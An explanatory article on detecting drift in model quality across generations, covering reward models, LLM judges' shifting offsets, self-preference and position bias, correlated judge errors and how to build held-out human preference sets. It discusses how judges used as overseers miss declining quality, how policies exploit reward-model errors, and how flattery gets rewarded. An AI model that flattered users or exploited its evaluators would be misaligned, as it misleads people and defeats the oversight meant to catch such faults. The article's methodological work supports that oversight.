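# Measuring drift from human intent across successive model generations

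## What drift from human intent is, and what can move besides the model

Developers use each language model to help make the next one. The older model generates some of the text its successor is trained on, and often grades the successor's answers. Each version in such a series is a *generation*. *Drift from human intent* is a change that builds up over generations and moves the models' answers away from what people want. Comparing scores across generations is a reliable way to detect drift only if the scorer and what people want stay the same, and either can change.

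### How human choices become a training signal

The classic method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* breaks into three steps. First, developers train a model that can follow a user's questions. Second, they collect preference data, in the simplest case by showing a person two answers to the same prompt and recording which one the person picks. They use many such choices to train a *reward model*, which scores any answer. Third, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. In this step the language model is called the *policy*, meaning a source of answers.

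The bridge from choices to numbers is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It assigns answers A and B hidden scores a and b, and sets

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b))).

If a is 1 point above b, the probability is 1/(1 + 0.37), or 0.73, so A should win about 73 comparisons in 100. Conversely, a 60% win rate corresponds to a gap of 0.41. The formula uses only the gap, so adding 5 to both scores leaves every predicted choice the same. The zero of a reward model's scale is therefore arbitrary, and average rewards of 7 from this year's reward model and 5 from last year's don't show which year's answers were better.

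A language model can also replace the human rater. Such a model, called a *judge*, scores answers or picks the better of two, for either evaluation or training. Developers use judges mostly because they are cheaper. Lambert estimates that one human preference label costs about a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while an AI label costs less than a cent. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model compares two answers using a written principle, and its picks become the preference data. More recently, developers have had models write a checklist for each prompt and grade answers against it. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, and AI labels the reverse. This matters here because more labels average out noise but don't reduce bias.

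One model generation can influence the next in several ways. Preference data works best when its answers come from the current model or a close relative, so each generation's output determines what the next reward model can learn about. Developers also train models directly on text from a stronger one, which they call distillation. An existing model's judgments also affect the next model when it labels the preference pairs or filters the training text. Model output can also reach later models through the public web. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) describes how the image generator Midjourney offers four pictures per request, the user enlarges a favourite, and a dataset called JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures, which are then available for training other models.

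### What stands in for human intent

Nobody can record intent directly, so developers record a proxy. This can be an immediate choice between two answers, a considered judgment that someone reaches after checking an answer or living with its consequences, or a written specification of how the model should behave.

Suppose a user asks whether a business plan will work. One reply praises the plan, and the other points out that the money runs out in month four. Many people would choose the praise at first and wish a month later that they had read the warning. A specification that forbids flattery also favours the warning. But specifications can conflict with considered judgment too. A nurse who asks for the maximum safe dose of a drug wants the figure, both at first and on reflection, while a cautious specification may call for a referral to a doctor instead.

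Lambert lists several reasons why raters' immediate choices go astray. Raters reward flattery, length and heavy formatting, usually without being told to. They give too much weight to the opening of an answer. The screen layout affects their choices, and labelling many examples in a row may shift their own preferences. Raters also only pick the better of two answers, and both may be wrong. Lambert considers it an open question whether paid raters follow their written instructions or their own values. Outsiders also cannot easily check whether practice matches the specification. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes the behaviour it wants, but does not publish how it turns that document into instructions for raters.

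Anyone who makes a claim about drift has to specify which proxy for human intent they used. If each model generation flattered users a little more than the last, scores based on people's immediate choices would rise while scores based on their considered judgment fell, and both measurements would be correct.

### Three things that can move

The model's answers can change, the judge can change, and the human standard can change. One line of notation keeps them apart:

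S(g, j) = Q_t(g) + O_j(g) + noise.

S(g, j) is the observed score that judge j gives to generation g. Q_t(g) is the quality of that generation's answers by the human standard of a stated date t, which means one proxy and one population of people on that date. O_j(g) is the judge's offset, the amount by which its scores sit above or below that standard. Noise is the part of the score that would change on a rerun with fresh prompts and answers. An offset that is equal for all answers reflects the judge's *severity*, which is how low or high it tends to score the same answers compared with a reference. The offset is written as a function of g because it is often unequal. Language models used as judges tend to favour their own answers, which Lambert reports as self-preference bias, so a generation that shares its ancestry with the judge may well have a higher offset than its predecessors.

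In an invented example, generation 3 scores 7.0 with the old judge and generation 4 scores 7.6 with the new one. Quality may have risen from 6.5 to 7.1, with both judges scoring 0.5 too high. It could also have fallen from 6.5 to 6.1, if the old judge scored 0.5 too high and the new one 1.5 too high. We can't tell which happened from the judges' scores alone.

Of the three things that can move, the human standard is the easiest to forget. Raters who have grown used to better answers may grade more harshly, and so may voters on public comparison sites. The group of raters also changes as people leave and others join. OpenAI and Anthropic both keep revising their written specifications. There is also some evidence that the models themselves change the standard. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, cite studies in which biased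 AI writing assistants shifted their users' opinions on the topic at hand, and in which AI help made people's creative work more alike.

This is why the t in Q_t needs a date. In the earlier example, quality rose from 6.5 to 7.1. If people have since become 0.8 points harder to please, the two generations now rate 5.7 and 6.3. The gain is 0.6 by either standard, but comparing the old rating of generation 3 with the new rating of generation 4 gives 6.5 against 6.3, a false decline. A judge that ran 0.5 high would now run 1.3 high, although the judge itself hasn't changed. This is the mild case, in which all ratings shift by the same amount. If people come to prefer short answers to thorough ones, the order of two generations can reverse between dates, so which one is better depends on the date.

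### Where the loop leads

Ferbach and colleagues study what happens over many rounds of the loop in the simplest case, where the curator never changes. A model produces K samples, a curator picks one with probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the curator's reward for that sample, and the next model trains on the picks. With K = 2, this is the Bradley-Terry model. They prove that the average of exp(r) rises every round, by at least an amount proportional to its variance, until the rewards converge to the highest level the first model could reach and the variance vanishes. When K is very large, each round multiplies the share of each kind of answer by exp(r) and rescales the shares to sum to 1, so even a small preference compounds. Two kinds of answer that start out equally common, with a reward gap of 1, are split 73 to 27 after one round and about 95 to 5 after three.

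The paper's title refers to optimising human preferences, but its proof holds for any reward function r, including one that involves no human. In one experiment, an image classifier curated the data, and the reward was its confidence in whatever category it assigned to each image. The reward did not specify a preferred category, but the classifier happened to be more confident about some categories than others, so the mix grew increasingly uneven over ten rounds of retraining. An AI judge with a slight preference for bullet points could cause similar unintended drift.

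Mixing in fresh reference data, such as real images, at every round limits the process but doesn't stop it. The average reward still ends above its starting level, while the distance from the reference data stays bounded, provided that curated samples make up less than half of the training data when the curator picks from two samples, or less than a quarter when it picks from four. Lambert is fairly relaxed about these problems. He argues that the collapse seen in research comes mostly from training on one model's unfiltered, repetitive output, and that human data, varied sources and strong quality filters largely avoid it. That seems right about collapse, but it is less reassuring about drift, because a quality filter is itself a curator with its own r.

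Developers also retrain the reward model on answers from the current policy, hoping to catch the reward model's mistakes. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows how this retraining can reinforce those mistakes instead. The usual training step treats the reward model as fixed, ignoring how the policy's current answers will affect the next reward model. The policy finds answers that the reward model overrates, and those answers fill the next training set. The paper gives a reason to watch for this failure rather than a prediction that it will occur. Its derivation assumes that the reward model has a single best fit to its data, which large neural networks generally lack, and in its small-scale tests the failure was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people value.

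In Wei and colleagues' model, users' preferences change along with the generator. Users curate the output, the next generation trains on what they chose, and their preferences then shift slightly towards the average of what that generation produces. If training uses only curated synthetic data, there are as many possible end points as there are kinds of output. At each end point, the generator produces only one kind of output and users want only that kind. A large enough head start determines which kind it is. In a 20-round experiment with an image generator, users who initially preferred airplanes ended with a model that drew airplanes more than 95% of the time, up from about 10%, and a run that began with a preference for cats converged on cats.

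With enough reference data in the mix, training reaches the same end point wherever it starts. When 90% of each round's training data came from a balanced set of real images, both runs stayed close to balanced. It is less clear how much reference data is enough. At the strength of preference used in the experiments, the proof requires a curated share of no more than about one part in ten billion, yet the experiments were stable at a tenth. The paper describes the constants in the proof as worst-case. The end point depends on the reference data and the mixing rate, and it may not be a good one. With half of the data from a balanced reference set, four of the less favoured categories still fell from an equal share of 10% to between 6% and 8%.

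The curators in this work are users and the outputs fall into a few distinct classes, so the figures do not carry over to chatbots trained with AI judges. One feature of the airplane run probably does carry over, which is that the users are perfectly content by the end. If asked to rate the model, they would report no drift, because their standard has shifted along with it. Only ratings recorded at the start would show how far both have moved.

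The result of the loop therefore depends on whoever or whatever does the choosing. Two series of models that start from the same weights and train on the same prompts can end up different because their curators differed slightly, even though each series' scores from its own curator will rise throughout. Series can also interfere with one another. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) reports an experiment with conflicting preferences in which stronger curation of one of two image models raised that model's reward and lowered the other's. To tell whether a series has drifted, one has to measure the curator as well as the model, using a reference that the curator did not produce.

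## Why a judge's scores cannot show that the judge has changed

Apart from noise, a judge's score shows only the sum of quality, Q, and the judge's offset, O. If the old judge gives one generation an average of 70 and the new judge gives the next 74, the answers may have improved by 4 points, or got 6 points worse while the judge became 10 points more lenient.

Many other explanations fit too. For any values of Q and O that match the scores, adding some number c to the new generation's quality and subtracting c from the new judge's offset leaves every score the same. Since c can differ from one generation to the next, a steady rise in scores is compatible with quality that rose, stayed flat or fell. Scoring more prompts reduces the noise in the estimate of Q + O, but it doesn't show how much of that sum is quality and how much is offset. Statisticians call a quantity *unidentified* when even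 unlimited data of the same kind would not determine it.

The offset can move without anyone deciding to replace the judge. Li (2026) points out in *Who Drifted* that a judge behind a commercial API can change when its provider updates the model unannounced, so a team whose scores drop can't tell whether its product got worse or the judge got stricter. Editing the judge's prompt can also move the offset. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), the judge accepted answers about as often as people did when the few example verdicts in its prompt were balanced or mostly rejections, but it became more lenient when they were overwhelmingly acceptances.

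### The same problem in win rates

Head-to-head comparisons cancel any offset that a judge applies equally to all answers, but they don't remove the judge's preference for a trait, such as confident wording, that each model generation shows slightly more than the last.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, add two terms to the Bradley-Terry model to describe such a judge:

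P(judge picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[θ_A − θ_B + c(x_A − x_B) + κ])).

θ is an answer's quality, x is how much of the trait it has, c is how strongly the judge favours the trait, and κ is the judge's preference for whichever answer it sees first. Suppose κ is zero and each generation has one more unit of the trait than the last. If the judge is indifferent to the trait (c is 0) and quality rises by 0.4 per generation, the judge sees a gap of 0.4 between successive generations, and the newer one wins 60% of the time. If c is 0.6 and quality falls by 0.2 per generation, the gap and the win rate are the same. After five steps, quality has risen by 2 in the first case and fallen by 1 in the second, but the expected votes are identical at every step. Having the judge compare the last generation directly with the first doesn't distinguish the cases either, because the gap is 2 in both.

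Xu and colleagues prove that this is true for any set of comparisons, because adding δ times x to every answer's quality and subtracting δ from c leaves every probability unchanged. They also checked it on 48 sets of verdicts from real judges. For each set, they varied c, refitted the qualities, and measured how much worse the model fitted the verdicts. The fit got no worse, even with 26 times as many comparisons. They acknowledge that the mathematics is old, but they object that people publish "debiased" scores as if the data had determined c, when the correction comes from an assumption that quality and the trait are unrelated.

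That assumption can be right. When researchers assigned wordiness independently of quality, the correction helped five cheap, biased judges find more of the best answers. But on a set of machine-written summaries, where people rated the longer ones higher, the correction made the ranking worse. The assumption seems especially doubtful for successive generations of a model, because the same training run changes both the quality and the style of the answers.

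Some parts of the offset can be measured with a suitable experiment. A preference for the first answer shows up when the judge sees each pair in both orders, because the order isn't a property of either answer. *BayesJudge* (2026) finds that without such swaps, position bias can't be separated from real preference. For other traits, Xu and colleagues write the same content in a terse and a wordy version, so that quality cancels and the verdict depends on c and κ alone. Repeating this test with each new judge would reveal any change in the preference for wordiness. But the method only works for traits that someone thought to vary, and it assumes that the two versions are equally good, which only people can confirm.

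### Running the judge again, or asking it

Rerunning a judge measures only the noise term, so a judge that gives the same verdict every time can still be wrong. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges. The most repeatable was Qwen 3 8B, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It was also the most biased by position, and it repeated that mistake on every run. Over pairs shown in both orders, it picked one position about 69% of the time, while an unbiased judge would pick each position half the time.

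*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates two things a good judge should do: keep its verdict when an edit leaves the substance alone, and change its verdict when an edit alters the substance. The paper proves that a judge's success rate on the first places no limit on its success rate on the second, because one can construct a judge with any pair of rates. For example, a judge that gives every answer the same score never changes its verdict, even when an edit alters the substance.

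They then tested seven judges on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Some edits to the claims changed only the wording or layout. Others widened the claim or removed a hedge, and human annotators confirmed that these changed the correct verdict. The judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. All seven were better at detecting widened claims than removed hedges. This is only one kind of fault, but it could build up slowly. If each model generation dropped a few more hedges than the last, judges like these would mostly miss the change.

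Asking the new judge whether it has become more lenient is not a reliable check, because the model answering is the one that has changed, and it has no record of the old standard unless someone supplies one. Indirect evidence also suggests that judges are unreliable about their own work. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) told judges that certain selections were their own or another model's. The judges scored selections labelled as their own higher and the others lower, regardless of who had made them. Without labels, the favouritism disappeared.

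### Adding more judges

Averaging over several judges replaces one judge's offset with the panel's average offset, and the algebra is the same as before. A panel helps to the extent that its members' errors cancel, which depends on how often they make the same ones. A standard formula turns the average correlation ρ between the errors of k judges into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

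*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied it to nine judges from seven model families. The judges answered 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and their answers were compared with the majority answer of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an infinitely large panel would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time. Differences in question difficulty explained only a small part of this shortfall.

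Better judges don't seem to solve this. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers with known correct choices. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Using frontier judges from different companies helped little, since they shared about as many errors as three Gemini models did. Adding five small open-weight judges to six frontier ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But a more independent panel isn't necessarily more accurate. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges alone.

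Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) compared 130 models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern. So if a developer keeps replacing a panel's members with newer models, the members may agree more often simply because they have become more alike.

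Goel and colleagues also found that self-preference extends to any model whose mistakes resemble the judge's, even after controlling for accuracy. The offset can therefore grow without anyone intending it as the models and judges in a series become more alike.

The researchers could measure all these correlations only because they knew the right answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Without an answer key, that agreement would have looked like a consensus. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the votes alone didn't show which one. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

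### Comparing the old judge with the new one

If the old judge is still available, both judges can score the same answers. Quality then cancels, so the difference between their scores is the difference between their offsets. In the opening example, suppose the new judge gives the old generation's answers 80 where the old judge gave them 70. The new judge is therefore 10 points more lenient on those answers. If it is equally lenient on the new generation's answers, quality has fallen by 6 points.

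Suppose the old judge also scores the new generation, and gives it 75. The model has then improved by 5 points on the old judge's scores and declined by 6 on the new judge's. The new judge may have acquired a bias against something the new generation does, or it may now detect errors that the old judge missed, which may be why the developer replaced the old judge. The four scores show that the judges differ, but not which is closer to what people want. Even if the two judges had agreed, they could have shared a bias. An old judge is useful as a fixed standard, but one has to check it against people as well.

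### Measuring the distance between answers

Another approach is to skip the judge and measure how far a model's answers have moved. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, do this with a Goal Drift Index. Their system has a model revise its work over up to 20 cycles, and the index compares the current answers with the original ones:

GDI = 0.38 × meaning + 0.12 × vocabulary + 0.21 × format + 0.29 × distribution.

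The meaning term compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content. The term equals (1 − s)/2, where s is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, so it is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they point in opposite directions. The vocabulary term compares how often each word occurs. The format term averages the relative changes in features such as length and number of lines, with each change capped at 1. The distribution term measures how far recent embeddings, as a group, have moved from the original group. If the index goes above 0.44, the revision stops.

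None of these terms depends on whether the change was good or bad. Suppose one model replaces a wrong answer with the correct one, and another model does the reverse. The meaning, vocabulary and distribution terms, which make up 79% of the index, are the same in both cases because those distances are symmetric. The size of a change doesn't show whether it was good or bad either. Changing a dose from 5 mg to 50 mg adds one character to an answer and could kill the patient, while a thorough rewrite of a muddled explanation may be just what the user wanted.

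Across the experiments' 189 tasks, quality rose by 18.3% on coding, 16.8% on maths and 3.8% on truthfulness. The average index was 0.320, 0.330 and 0.354 respectively, with a spread of about 0.12 between tasks within each group. So the answers moved about the same distance whether they improved a lot or only a little.

Human labels of which answers had drifted determined SAHOO's weights and threshold. But the calibration set was small (the paper says 18 tasks in one place and six in another), and it can't show whether the same signals will track human intent in later models. Sahoo and colleagues also acknowledge that the index may miss misalignment that was already present in the original model. A later model that kept the same faults would score close to zero. The index is better thought of as an easy-to-run alarm that alerts developers to changes people should review.

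### What does separate the two

Separating quality from offset requires information about quality that doesn't come from the judge. SAHOO's quality figures came from sources such as tests for code and exact matches with the right answer for maths. On such tasks, an answer key is a scorer with zero offset, apart from any mistakes in the key, and it doesn't change unless someone edits it.

Goel and colleagues had models answer exam questions in their own words, and had judges mark the answers without a key. They measured each model's accuracy with the same questions in multiple-choice form. The judge Qwen2.5-72B marked a smaller model from its own family, Qwen2.5-7B, as 71% correct, and Llama-3.1-70B as 67% correct. On the multiple-choice questions, the two models scored 41% and 51%. The judge's offsets were therefore about 30 and 16 points, and the difference between them was enough to reverse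 the order of the models. The offsets are rough because the two question formats may not be equally hard, but nobody would have found the reversal from the judge's marks alone.

Checkable tasks are easy to rerun, and any developer who replaces a judge should use them, but they only cover correctness. There is no answer key for whether a reply to someone with a failing business plan was too flattering, or whether an explanation was too long. A judge could come to favour flattery much more without its marks on maths problems changing.

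A judge's skill at checking facts is also a poor guide to how well it predicts preferences. Norman and colleagues ranked their 21 judges on MT-Bench, which records experts' choices between chatbot answers, and on JudgeBench, which has objectively correct labels. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 ranked 17th and 5th. Part of this is chance, because the judges' MT-Bench results were so close that small differences moved them several places. Still, a developer who tested judges only on checkable tasks could easily pick the wrong one for other tasks.

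For everything else, the outside reference has to be human ratings. Subtracting the human rating of an answer from the judge's score gives the judge's offset from the human standard. Li proves that when the answers and their human labels are both fixed, no change to the model can affect this offset, so a lasting shift in it must come from the judge.

Human ratings can also show whether a judge's reaction is a bias. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) added a marker to each answer, such as an appeal to authority or popular opinion, without changing the answer's body. Judges' scores fell by 0.57 to 1.56 points, depending on the marker. Human raters' scores changed by no more than 0.30 points, so the judges were overreacting even if the markers are some evidence of quality. Human labels also supply information that the win-rate model lacks. When Xu and colleagues used them to fit a correction for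 length and formatting, one judge's agreement with people on a set of deliberately misleading pairs rose from 58% to 86%.

The judge can't replace much of this labelling either. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting its bias can cut the number of trusted labels needed by more than half.

To detect a new judge that has come to rely on length and layout, a set of human labels needs pairs in which people prefer the answer that looks less impressive. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors using only the surface form of two answers, and these reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. A judge that relied on length and layout would therefore match many of those votes for the wrong reason.

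## Building and renewing a held-out preference set

A *held-out preference set* is a collection of answer pairs with recorded human choices that developers keep out of all training and tuning. To test a judge, they have it pick the better answer in each pair and count how often its pick matches the human choice. Because the answers and human choices stay the same between tests, a fall in agreement too large to be due to chance means the judge has changed.

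### Choosing the prompts and answers

Prompts should come from real use, in known proportions, and not from a public test. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) takes about 70% of its prompts from unreleased questions that people had put to chatbots. The team checked the prompts for overlap with twenty common benchmarks and cut about 3,000 candidates down to 1,865.

A plain sample of real use contains few examples of rare faults, so developers have to add some. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes judges at Netflix that check short explanations of why the service recommended a title. The starting set held about 900 explanations that people had marked pass or fail. Some came from the live system's generator, experts wrote others to illustrate known faults, and a language model wrote a third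 group close to the line between pass and fail. About 54% were failures, far more than the system normally produces, because a set with few failures can't show how well a judge catches them. A judge's agreement with human labels on such a set differs from its agreement on everyday traffic, unless developers reweight each type of case by its share of that traffic.

The pairs should include both clear cases and near-ties. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), the first widely used public test of reward models, was built from 2,985 pairs. The easiest pairs matched an answer graded 10 out of 10 against one graded 1, and small reward models scored 100% on some parts of the test. A judge's score on pairs like these would change only if the judge became much worse. Near-ties show drift sooner, because a judge that starts to give length slightly more weight will first change its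 verdict where the answers are almost equal.

RewardBench also has a section of hard pairs, in which the worse answer looks more impressive. For example, it may be a polished reply to a slightly different question. The best reward model of early 2024 picked the better answer in 96.9% of the ordinary chat pairs and 76.8% of the hard ones.

### Recording what people chose

Several people should rate each pair, and the developer should keep every vote. If 60% of people prefer answer A, even a perfect judge agrees with a randomly chosen person only 60% of the time. If half the pairs in a set split 60–40 and the other half split 95–5, the highest possible agreement is 77.5%. Lambert and colleagues put this ceiling at 60% to 70% for some older sets of human choices, so a score of 75% could be almost perfect on one set and mediocre on another. Scoring against the majority vote raises the ceiling,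 but it treats a 3–2 split like a 5–0 one. The developer can use the individual votes to report agreement on close and clear pairs separately.

Raters and judges should both be able to call a tie, and the developer has to decide beforehand how ties count. In *IsoVRBench* (2026), a test of reward models for video, one model scored 21% of pairs as ties. Leaving ties out instead of counting them as errors moved that model from seventh place to second, and moved a model that never gave ties from second to fifth. Changing this rule between generations could therefore create a false decline or hide a real one.

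Raters also need a written guide that covers whether to give a first impression or check the facts, how to treat length, and when a refusal is the right answer. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave each pair its own guideline, with notes on how objective and how controversial the choice was. Their annotators had to check facts with a search engine and could consult language models, as long as they made the final decision themselves. Allowing this is risky in a set meant to detect drift, because a rater who consults a current model may copy its preferences into the reference.

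The guide should be stored with the labels, under a version number. When Netflix's reviewers keep finding a fault that the guide doesn't cover, experts revise the guide and then retune the judges to match. This is sensible for a product, but it means the judge and the human standard move together, so their agreement can stay high while both change. Only a comparison with the older labels and guide would reveal the change.

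A complete record has the prompt, both full answers, the model that wrote each, the order in which raters saw them, the date, the version of the guide, and each person's vote and reasons. The reasons take extra work to collect but are useful. Netflix's raters explained every fail, so Kong and colleagues could find cases that simple agreement counts as successes even though the judge had rejected an explanation for the wrong reason.

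### How many pairs it takes

Suppose the old judge agrees with people on 75% of pairs, and the developer wants to notice if the new one agrees on only 70%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size, and a 5% chance of announcing a difference when there is none. The number of pairs is then roughly

n = 7.85 × V / d²,

where d is the fall (0.05), V is the variance that the two judges' results contribute per pair, and 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the two error rates.

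If each judge scores its own sample, V is 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.3975, and n is about 1,250 pairs per judge, or 2,500 in all.

If both judges score the same pairs, the ones on which both are right or both are wrong cancel out. Suppose the judges differ in correctness on 15% of pairs. Only the old judge is then right on 10%, and only the new one on 5%, which makes V = 0.15 − 0.05² = 0.1475. The formula gives 463 pairs, and a more exact version gives about 470. Because both judges score the same 470 pairs, the total number needed falls by more than a factor of five.

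The saving is larger when the judges differ less often, so shared errors help here, although they make a panel of judges less useful. At the error correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues found among frontier judges, two judges with these scores would differ on about 18% of pairs, and the set would need about 560 pairs. At Kohli's figure of 0.39, they would differ on about 24%, and the set would need about 770.

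With five raters per pair, 470 pairs require 2,350 labels, which cost between about $2,000 and $25,000 at one to ten dollars each. A set of this size is only large enough to monitor the overall score. If advice questions are a tenth of the set and the new judge gets 30 points worse on them, the overall score falls by 3 points, which the test will probably not detect. Detecting a 5-point fall separately in each of five categories takes about 470 pairs per category.

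Two judges can also have the same overall score but disagree on many pairs. If the old judge scores 75%, and the new one corrects its mistakes on 8% of pairs but makes new mistakes on another 8%, the new judge also scores 75%. Comparing their verdicts pair by pair reveals the change and requires no extra data.

### Keeping the set secret

The simplest leak is a test prompt that ends up in the training data. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a typical check, which removed 27 of 12,999 training prompts. It removed a prompt if the text matched a test prompt apart from trivial differences, or if the two shared enough word sequences and a specific detail, such as a quoted title or a name. Checks like this take little compute, but they can miss a thoroughly reworded prompt.

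Tuning with a held-out set can also spoil it, even if no model is trained on it. Each time a developer uses the set to choose between two judge prompts or two versions of a reward model, the choice depends partly on which one happens to suit those pairs. Liu and colleagues used their main human-labelled set to pick the best reward model, find its weak spots, and supply examples for the language models that labelled more data, so it could no longer serve as an independent test. They kept another human-labelled set for checking progress and did not use its scores in any step of the process. A set for measuring drift needs to be kept separate in the same way.

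Public sets are hard to protect. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) reports that filtering the training data more closely raised a reward model's RewardBench score from 93.8 to 96.3. It discusses possible contamination of the training prompts and leaves open whether the signal had improved or the model had merely fitted the test. Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench and RewardBench 2 scores tracked each other less closely for other developers' reward models than for the ones they trained themselves, and they suspect that developers may have been optimising for the older test.

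Comparing scores on a public set with scores on a fresh one can at least suggest contamination. *D&A* (2026) tested a method that improves language models' scoring of robot videos. With Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the method helped a lot on one benchmark but not at all on another, RBM-EVAL-OOD. The paper hypothesizes that Google had trained the model on RBM-EVAL-OOD. It offers no direct proof, and outsiders rarely can. A developer with a private set can do better by labelling extra pairs at the start and keeping them in reserve. If scores on the regularly used pairs later rise while scores on the reserve don't, the regular pairs have probably leaked or influenced the tuning.

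The reserve also helps with commercial judges. A judge behind an API has to receive the prompt and answers, so its provider could in principle store them, but the developer never needs to share the human labels.

### How the set ages

Even a well-maintained set becomes less informative as judges improve. The best score on RewardBench was 89.0 in the original paper, and by 2025 several reward models had passed 94. At that level, most of the remaining disagreements may be odd cases or faulty labels. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results when developers used the reward models in training.

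RewardBench 2 was meant to restore some headroom. It added new prompts and tests that cover factual accuracy, following precise instructions such as avoiding a certain letter, and questions with several equally good answers. In most of the test, the model must pick the correct answer from four instead of two, so guessing scores 25% rather than 50%. Scores fell by about 20 points on average, and the best model reached 84.1. The table shows results that Liu and colleagues report for five models. The last column comes from PPE, a collection of human votes on chatbot answers.

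| Model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | PPE human votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 90.2 | 56.3 | 61.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 94.3 | 75.3 | 63.6 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 76.5 | 64.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 93.7 | 78.2 | 70.6 |
| GPT-4o | 86.7 | 64.9 | 67.7 |

Scores fall by 15.5 to 33.9 points, so no single correction converts old scores to new ones. Part of the fall comes from the change in format from two-way choices to picking the best of four. A model that is right in 94.3% of two-way choices would pick the best of four about 84% of the time if its three comparisons were independent, so the format could account for up to 10 points of the second model's 19-point fall.

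GPT-4o is the worst of the five on RewardBench but second best at predicting human votes. Neither version of RewardBench really tests preference. Malik and colleagues based RewardBench 2's labels on correctness to avoid subjective choices, and for factual questions they used labels that two language models agreed on, so it can't replace human choices.

Researchers still use these sets in 2026, sometimes in altered form. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) drops the RewardBench 2 questions that have several right answers and uses 500 of the other cases to develop its judges. This leaves 1,263 for the test, so its scores are not comparable with scores on the full set. RM-Bench, which reuses RewardBench's prompts to test for subtle errors and bias towards style, is nearly saturated. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces a comparison in which an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model from 2024 averages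 64.7 and one of its successors averages 96.0.

Harder questions don't help if the answers come from outdated models. Some of RewardBench's chat pairs use answers from Alpaca, Llama 2 and davinci-003, which were all old by 2025. A judge may catch every mistake in those answers and still miss the mistakes that current models make.

Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, studied how a change of cases affects an unchanged judge. They took conversations with shopping chatbots that people had rated from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation, arranged them in streams of 500 turns, and abruptly changed the mix after turn 214. In one of the three kinds of stream, the average error of a GPT judge with a fixed prompt rose from about 0.5 points to about 0.75. (These figures are back-calculated from the paper's published comparisons with that judge.) In the other two kinds,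 the error fell from just over 0.8 to just over 0.6. A change of cases can therefore make an unchanged judge look much worse or better, though the experiment was small, with one dataset and three samples of each kind of stream.

Updating the judge's prompt on recent human ratings eventually reduced the error, but sometimes increased it during the transition. In one kind of stream, a judge with a regularly rewritten rubric had an error of 0.36 before the change and 1.10 just after it. After the next scheduled rewrite, the error rose to 1.33, about twice that of the fixed prompt, before falling to 0.44. By default, the system chose among new prompts by testing them on the previous batch of cases, which at that rewrite all came from before the change. This may partly explain why the rewrite didn't help, and it suggests that an outdated test set can lead developers to pick the wrong judge.

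### What a level score leaves open

If a judge scores 75% on the same set two years in a row, it still agrees about as often with the people who originally labelled those answers. It may have become worse at judging the answers that current models write. People may also have changed their minds, which the original labels wouldn't reflect. The score also provides no evidence on whether the newest model has drifted, because the set contains none of that model's answers.

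A good benchmark score also doesn't guarantee good training. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same language model. Reward models with RewardBench 2 scores as far apart as 49.8 and 68.5 produced about equally good results. Some of the highest scorers produced worse results, apparently because they were built on a different model from the one being trained. Checking a reward model for a particular training run requires pairs of answers from the current policy.

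### Renewing the set

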